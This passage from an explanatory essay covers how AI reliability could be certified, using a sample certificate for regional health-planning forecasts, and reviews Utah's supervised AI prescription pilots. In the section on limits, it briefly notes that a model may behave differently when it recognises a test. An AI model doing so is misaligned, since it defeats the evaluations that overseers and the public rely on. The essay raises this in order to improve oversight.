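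Repeated attempts by one developer always need a correction, because a developer who could submit 20 slightly different versions would probably get one through. The certifier could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt and 1.25% on the second, then keep halving the allowance for each later attempt, so the total never exceeds 5%. This works only if the certifier records every failed attempt, including those made with other certifiers.

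### A sample certificate

Here is what a certificate for the regional health planners might look like, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model X, version of 3 October, high reasoning effort, prompt version 4, no web search |
| Claim | The 90% intervals contain the true figure for at least 85% of questions in the domain |
| Recalibration | Intervals widened by a fixed rule, fitted on 100 other questions. The claim covers the corrected intervals only |
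| Domain | Questions from planners that ask for a number describing their own region, up to one month ahead |
| Task mix | Admissions and beds 45%, common infections 30%, vaccination 20%, rare outbreaks 5% |
| Sample | 400 questions based on a random sample of the planners' logs, all from one flu season. Worth about 80 independent questions, assuming a correlation of 0.01 between misses |
| Coverage | 368 of 400, or 92%. Lower bound 85.5% |
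| Coverage by group | Admissions and beds 167 of 180, common infections 111 of 120, vaccination 75 of 80, rare outbreaks 15 of 20 |
| Information score | 0.62 against past figures. Lower bound 0.47, minimum 0.45 |
| Unanswered questions | None |
| Attempts | First attempt, one domain tested, 5% chance of error |
| Exclusions | Longer forecasts, national figures, advice about patients, and questions with no checkable answer (about a quarter of those in the logs) |
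| Expiry | 12 months after issue, or earlier if a condition for withdrawal applies |

The model only just passes. If the 400 questions were independent, the lower bound would be 89%, but they share a flu season, and the assumed correlation of 0.01 lowers the bound to 85.5%. With a correlation of 0.012, it would be 84.9% and the model would fail. The certificate therefore has to state the assumed correlation, so that a reader who doubts it can redo the calculation.

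The results by group are for planners whose work differs from the average. The model's intervals contained the truth for only 15 of the 20 questions about rare outbreaks, which gives a lower bound of 57%. The overall claim still holds for the stated mix, but a planner who works only on rare outbreaks shouldn't rely on it.

Some of these terms already appear in real agreements. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement* (2026) lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12. It covers only renewals of drugs on an attached list. The company needs written approval to change its procedures and permission to mention the agreement in its advertising. The agreement relaxes some licensing rules and expressly disclaims state endorsement of the technology, so it isn't a certificate of reliability. But its advertising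 rule would be useful to a certifier, because a company could easily shorten "certified for health planning" to "certified for health" in a brochure.

### When the certificate should end early

A certificate should lapse if the developer changes anything in its first entry, including the prompt, reasoning effort or tools. It should also lapse if the developer adds a new correction, even one that looks like an improvement. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, fitting a correction on other domains cut the share of answers above a 50% acceptance threshold from 74% to 37% and led to worse decisions overall.

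Changes to a model can be hard to detect. Anyone with an open-weight model can check that its files have not changed, but users of a model on the developer's servers usually have only its name and date. Afrin and Shihab had only these to identify the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 they tested. The certifier can require the developer to announce changes, and can also ask the model a small set of private questions every week. A sudden shift in the answers would be a reason to suspend the certificate while the developer explains.

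The claim no longer holds if the task mix changes, but the test results remain useful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the results separate from the operational profile, so an assessor can update the profile and recalculate. If rare outbreaks grew from 5% to 20% of the planners' questions, the estimated coverage would fall from 92% to 89%. The lower bound would drop below 85%, so the certifier would have to withdraw the certificate or test the AI on more questions about rare outbreaks.

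If test questions leaked before the test and the model could have seen them in training or found them online, the score is worthless and the certificate is void. If they leaked afterwards, the result still stands for the version tested, but the certifier can't reuse them for the next version.

Poor results in use should also end a certificate. The certifier can keep scoring a random sample of the planners' questions as the true figures arrive, and withdraw the certificate if coverage is clearly below 85%. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is gentler. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan isn't good enough. Either side can also end the agreement at any time without giving a reason.

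### What the certificate can't show

Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about rare, severe failures. If none of the 400 answers were dangerously wrong and the questions were independent, the certifier could rule out a rate of dangerous answers above about 0.75%. If the planners asked 50,000 questions a year, that rate would still mean 375 dangerous answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety for this reason. A system that rarely fails can still be unsafe if its failures are catastrophic, and frequent harmless mistakes can make a system unreliable without making it unsafe.

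The certificate also covers single answers, not long chains of actions by an agent. Certifying an agent would require a separate test on whole assignments.

A program either passes its tests or doesn't, but for many tasks people don't agree on what counts as a failure. Readers judge an email partly by its style, for example. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest that their method could use scores between 0 and 1 for such tasks, perhaps from several raters. The result would then depend on the raters and their criteria, so the certificate would have to describe both.

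Deliberate misuse needs a different kind of analysis. A sample of ordinary questions contains few from attackers, who look for inputs that make a model fail and then use them repeatedly. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model that people use in open-ended ways. For catastrophic misuse, they discuss risk models that trace the steps from an AI capability to the eventual harm and estimate the probability of each step. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so its score may not describe its behaviour in ordinary use.

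### Utah's acne prescriptions

Another way to gain confidence in a model is to let it do real work under supervision and loosen the supervision as its record grows. Utah began a one-year pilot of this approach on 5 October 2026 with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from a list of approved topical treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe pills.

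ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

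Other reports differ on some details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 patients in addition to the first 100.

To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. If the agreement target refers to the observed rate, 95 agreements in 100 cases would be enough, but the lower bound on the true rate would be only 90%. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of meeting that target. If the state put the burden of proof on the company, as a certifier should, it would require 99 agreements in 100 cases.

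A hundred patients without a serious adverse event would rule out only a rate above about 3%. It would also be weak evidence about the AI on its own, because in the first stage two physicians have already approved every prescription.

Agreement with physicians is an imperfect measure of quality too. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept it without much thought. Agreement can also be high because most cases have the same answer. If physicians would approve 95% of renewal requests, an AI that approved every request would agree with them 95% of the time. The Doctronic agreement partly deals with this by requiring separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals.

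The 10% sample in the last stage would find frequent mistakes but could easily miss occasional ones. If the AI issued 200 prescriptions a month and four were unsuitable, a random sample of 20 would miss all four about 65% of the time. Over six months at the same rate, the chance of missing every unsuitable prescription would fall to about 8%.

Unlike an examination, the pilot involves the app's real users, so nobody has to guess the task mix, and weekly check-ins show whether their skin improves. The narrow choice of treatments limits the harm from a mistake. Nolla's chief medical adviser says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot, and Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. With thousands of cases, chance would matter much less than whether the cases resembled those of the app's patients and whether the clinicians decided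 before seeing the AI's answer.

Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic shows why it also matters who does the checking. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, about three months after the pilot began, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the 14 members signed the board's letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months. But the sample was small and the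 physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. For the acne pilot, officials involved board members in the planning.

A state pilot can't settle every legal question either. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules but not federal ones. Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration.

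An examination and a supervised trial could work well together. For acne, the examiner could first test the AI on several hundred past cases, with dermatologists choosing treatments without seeing the AI's answers. Only a system that passed would go on to treat patients under supervision. During the trial, a physician could choose a treatment for each patient in a random sample before seeing the AI's choice, which would show whether the examination result held up in practice. This would take physicians longer than approving the AI's prescriptions, but they would do it only for the sample.
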